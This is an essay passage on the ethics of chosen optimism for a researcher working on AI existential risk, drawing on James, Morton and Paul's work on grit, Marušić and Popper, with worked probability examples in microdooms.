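William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, thought people could sometimes be right to believe more than the evidence supports. He imagined a climber in the Alps who can reach safety only by a leap he has never tried. If the climber dwells on the danger, he will hesitate, jump badly and fall. James concluded that the climber should believe he can make the leap, because believing it helps make it true.

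Suppose the climber has a 40% chance of landing safely if he doubts himself and a 60% chance if he is confident. Confidence then raises his chance by 20 percentage points. Whether he has to believe something false to get this benefit depends on how confident he must be. If it is enough to think that he will probably make it, that belief is correct as soon as he holds it. The same is true of the belief that he will probably fall, so the evidence doesn't favour either, and he may as well hold the useful one. But if he jumps well only when he is 95% sure, he has to overestimate his chance by 35 points.

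Confidence may also help by degrees. Suppose that if he puts his chance at c, his real chance is

0.4 + 0.2c.

The only estimate that matches his real chance is then 50%. He can raise that chance to 60% by becoming certain of success, but his estimate will be 40 points too high.

His mistake does no harm if he has to jump anyway. But suppose he could instead wait for a rescue party with a 70% chance of reaching him in time. If he is already 95% sure he can make the leap, he will jump and lower his chance of survival by 10 percentage points. He would do better to compare the leap's 60% chance with the rescue party's 70% first, and to work up his confidence only if he decides to jump.

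In *Grit*, an article about perseverance, Morton and Paul (2019) doubt that beliefs of this kind help much with long and difficult goals, because believing in success is rarely enough to bring it about. A public speaker mainly needs confidence, but most goals depend more directly on practice and effort, which an overconfident person may neglect. They do cite an experiment on spatial reasoning by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker in which confidence seemed to matter. Men usually do better than women on such tests, but the difference nearly disappeared when participants had to answer every question, even if they were unsure.

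Suppose confidence helps the researcher as much as it helps the climber, multiplying what she achieves by one and a half. Her career then averts 24 microdooms instead of 16, which is worth an expected 64,000 more lives. But it raises humanity's chance of survival only from 10.0016% to 10.0024%. If all 1,100 people in the field achieved one and a half times as much, the logarithmic model implies that the chance would rise from 10% to about 10.7%, so it would still be false to believe that humanity will probably survive. James's argument may therefore justify some extra confidence in her own abilities, but it gives her no reason to change her forecast for the world.

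James also applied the argument to groups. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers, he observed, because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If they all believed the others would resist, they would all resist and the robbery would fail. An agreement to slow down AI development could work the same way, since each company or government may be willing to join only if it expects the others to. A shared belief could then change the odds a great deal. But a passenger who convinces only himself will stand up alone, so he needs to change what the others expect. He can do that honestly by telling them he will stand up if they do.

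### How much bad news should it take to quit?

Morton and Paul think people often abandon hard goals because they lose confidence that more effort will succeed, rather than because they are weak-willed. Most long projects look doomed at some point. Someone who switched whenever another option looked more promising would need a lot of luck to finish one.

They answer that commitment can reasonably raise the amount of evidence a person requires before she changes her mind about her prospects. A student who has not yet chosen a subject can rule out English after one disastrous grade, but once she has committed to physics, one bad exam is no longer enough to show that she can't do it. An outsider doesn't have to decide whether to carry on, so he doesn't have the same reason to be slow to conclude that she will fail.

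But she shouldn't ignore the bad exam. She should take it as evidence about how well she is doing now, perhaps study differently, and keep it in mind. If the bad results continue, she should eventually lower her estimate sharply. A commitment also doesn't make it reasonable to pursue a hopeless goal. An adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in under ten minutes has enough evidence that she won't become a world-class runner.

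All this assumes that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. Morton and Paul develop their view for plain beliefs, not probabilities, but a researcher can get a similar effect by deciding how much weight to give a setback. Suppose she gives a new method a 60% chance of being sound. If she thinks a failed experiment is twice as likely with an unsound method as with a sound one, three failures lower her estimate to 16%. If she thinks it is only 1.3 times as likely, because good ideas often fail at first, three failures lower her estimate to 41%. In a young field, nobody may know which ratio is right. But even with a ratio of 1.3, ten failures lower her estimate to just under 10%.

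*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to Morton and Paul's article, objects that they leave it unclear how a person's reasoning before she commits herself fits with her reasoning afterwards. If the student gets a bad physics result the day before she chooses her subject, she may reasonably decide that she is no good at it. If she gets it the day after, she may reasonably carry on. Yet the result is the same evidence about her ability on both days. Morton and Paul can explain why a mistaken decision to quit would harm her more on the second day, but that will not satisfy someone who thinks that only evidence should settle what a person believes.

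Persistence also has drawbacks. PBS's *Grit or Quit* describes an experiment in which people tried to solve as many word puzzles as possible, without knowing that some had no solution. People with higher scores for grit solved no more puzzles than the others and spent longer on the impossible ones. In another experiment, players could stop a game and take $1, or continue and receive $2 if they won and nothing if they lost. Continuing pays more on average only if the chance of winning is above 50%, but grittier players were more likely than others to continue when they were losing.

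Morton and Paul accept that perseverance suits some circumstances better than others. If a student from a poor family stays in a course and fails it, he may lose his funding and have to leave college. So he should perhaps stay alert to early signs of failure even after committing himself.

### Resolving to do what one will probably not do

The philosopher Berislav Marušić, whose view Morton and Paul discuss, goes further. He argues that someone who sincerely resolves to run a marathon ought to believe that she will run it, even if she knows that most people who make this resolution never do. Whether she runs is up to her, so she should settle the question by considering her reasons for running rather than by predicting her own behaviour. The failure rate can still give her a reason to train harder, or to choose another goal in the first place.

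It does sound odd to say, "I resolve to run it, but I probably won't." But a friend deciding whether to bet on her may sensibly go by the failure rate. Marušić limits his argument to actions that are up to the person, meaning that she will succeed if she keeps trying. Morton and Paul reply that this leaves out nearly every case in which people need grit. A new PhD student can't yet know whether continued effort will be enough, but she can commit herself fully while remaining unsure.

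The researcher's success and humanity's are separate questions, and continued effort on her part affects them to very different degrees:

| Question | Is it up to her? | How she should treat evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Will I keep working carefully and report my results honestly? | Almost entirely | Mainly as a guide to what might tempt her to stop |
| Will my project produce something useful? | Partly | As a reason to quit only when it is strong |
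| Will humanity survive? | Hardly at all | As an outsider would |

Marušić's argument applies to the first question. If she resolves to report her results honestly, she shouldn't use the fact that other people cut corners to predict that she will. Morton and Paul's argument applies to the second question.

Neither gives her much reason to be stubborn about the third. She might say that she needs to protect her forecast for humanity too, because she would quit if it were too gloomy. But a low chance of survival is not in itself a reason to quit. If it also means that her work can achieve less, as on the logistic curve, she needs to know that when she compares careers.

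She should also respond more quickly to evidence that her project is doing harm than to evidence that it is failing. Morton and Paul think the benefits of a high threshold far outweigh its disadvantages, which is plausible when a student risks mainly her own time. But if the researcher's project brings dangerous systems closer, other people bear the consequences of her persistence.

### The case against choosing optimism

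A person might still choose to overestimate the odds because it helps her get up in the morning. Morton and Paul warn that such illusions can hide what must change for a project to succeed. They are also wary of keeping "two sets of books", their term for holding an honest estimate but acting on a more hopeful one. They compare it to believing a ladder is faulty and climbing it as if it were sound. In their view, hope is easiest to justify for people without good alternatives, such as prisoners and the seriously ill, whereas the researcher could have another career.

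They concede that it may make sense to act on an unlikely assumption if far more is at stake when it is true. Someone trying to prevent extinction may well be in that position. But she can reach the same decision by multiplying the probability she actually believes by the stakes, so she doesn't need a separate set of assumptions for making decisions.

Optimism also misleads other people when they rely on her judgement. Suppose a company asks her whether to build a powerful system now or wait until people understand it better. Her honest estimate would be that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if the company builds it now and a 30% chance if it waits. If she has talked herself into believing that the first figure is 50%, she will tell the company to go ahead. Following her advice would lower humanity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, or 200,000 microdooms. Even if there is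 only a one in 10,000 chance that her advice determines the company's decision, the expected loss is 20 microdooms, while the extra confidence raised the expected benefit of her own work by only 8.

She can't easily keep her optimism out of such advice, because if the optimism works, she sincerely believes it. The kind of hope Martin describes is safer, because it doesn't change the estimate she would give the company.

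### Popper's duty

People who argue for optimism sometimes call it a duty, but they do not always clearly credit the phrase's author. kovasap, in *Optimism*, a personal web page, credits a version of it to "Karl Popper and/or Immanuel Kant". Quote Differ's *Eric Schmidt Misquotes David Deutsch, Omits Popper Attribution* reports that the physicist David Deutsch paraphrased the idea and credited Popper, and that Schmidt, the former head of Google, then quoted Deutsch but left out the credit to Popper.

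*All Life is Problem Solving* (Popper, 1999) reprints an interview that Popper gave to the German magazine Der Spiegel in April 1992. He warned about nuclear weapons and said that humanity would probably die out one day, most likely because of a microbe. The interviewers remarked that some of his comments were very pessimistic for a man who had always called himself an optimist. He replied, "Optimism is a duty," and explained that people must concentrate on what needs to be done and on what they are responsible for. He may have used the phrase earlier.

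A similar passage appears in his book *The Myth of the Framework* (1994). Quote Differ's *David Deutsch Misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework* gives its wording, in which Popper says it is "our duty to remain optimists" and concludes that people should fight for a better world instead of prophesying evil. (Popper did credit Kant with a duty, but it was the duty to work for peace.)

In a 1991 lecture reprinted in the same book as the interview, Popper said his optimism concerned only the present. He thought Western societies were the best that had ever existed, and that their past improvements showed further ones were possible. This gave him hope for the future, but he made no prediction and added that humanity might be wiped out tomorrow. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe can therefore be an optimist in Popper's sense. The lecture's two English translations differ on how likely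 he thought progress was. In the book, he says progress cannot even be called likely, while in *Against What May Be Called the Cynical Interpretation of History* (2008) he calls it probable. The book's wording fits better with his refusal to predict.

Popper distrusted prophecy partly because of his own experience. At 16 he worked for the Communist Party in Vienna, believing that science had proved socialism inevitable and that he had a duty to help it along, even when the party lied. Then the police shot several young demonstrators, and he realised that he had never examined the proof. He had relied on other people's approval, and they had relied on each other's and his. People can make the same mistake when they convince one another that AI will turn out well, or that everyone is doomed.

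But Popper's advice to stop asking what will happen goes too far for someone choosing a career, who needs some idea of which dangers are likely and where she could help. He did not quite follow it himself, as his guess about the microbe shows.

*The Principle of Optimism* gives another reason not to treat the future as settled. In Deutsch's example, a condemned prisoner has promised to make the king's horse talk. The prisoner might persuade the king to repeal the law, escape, or learn a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Each possibility is unlikely, but he needs only one to come true. If he had fifty independent chances of 1% each, he would have about a 40% chance of avoiding execution. He also can't know what he will think of tomorrow, so he shouldn't plan as if he will never have a new idea.

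That is a good argument against being certain of doom, but it doesn't show how good the odds are. The prisoner doesn't know that he has fifty chances, and the king may have new ideas too. Similarly, people may discover a way to make AI safe that nobody has yet imagined, or a way to build it faster.

In the 1991 lecture, Popper praised the White Rose, a group of students and one teacher in Munich who called for resistance to Hitler's war in the winter of 1942–43. The Nazis executed six of them. In Popper's view, they had almost no chance of succeeding themselves but hoped that others would continue what they had started. A researcher who doubts she will see AI made safe can work with a similar hope, leaving behind methods and trained colleagues for people who may have a better chance than she does.
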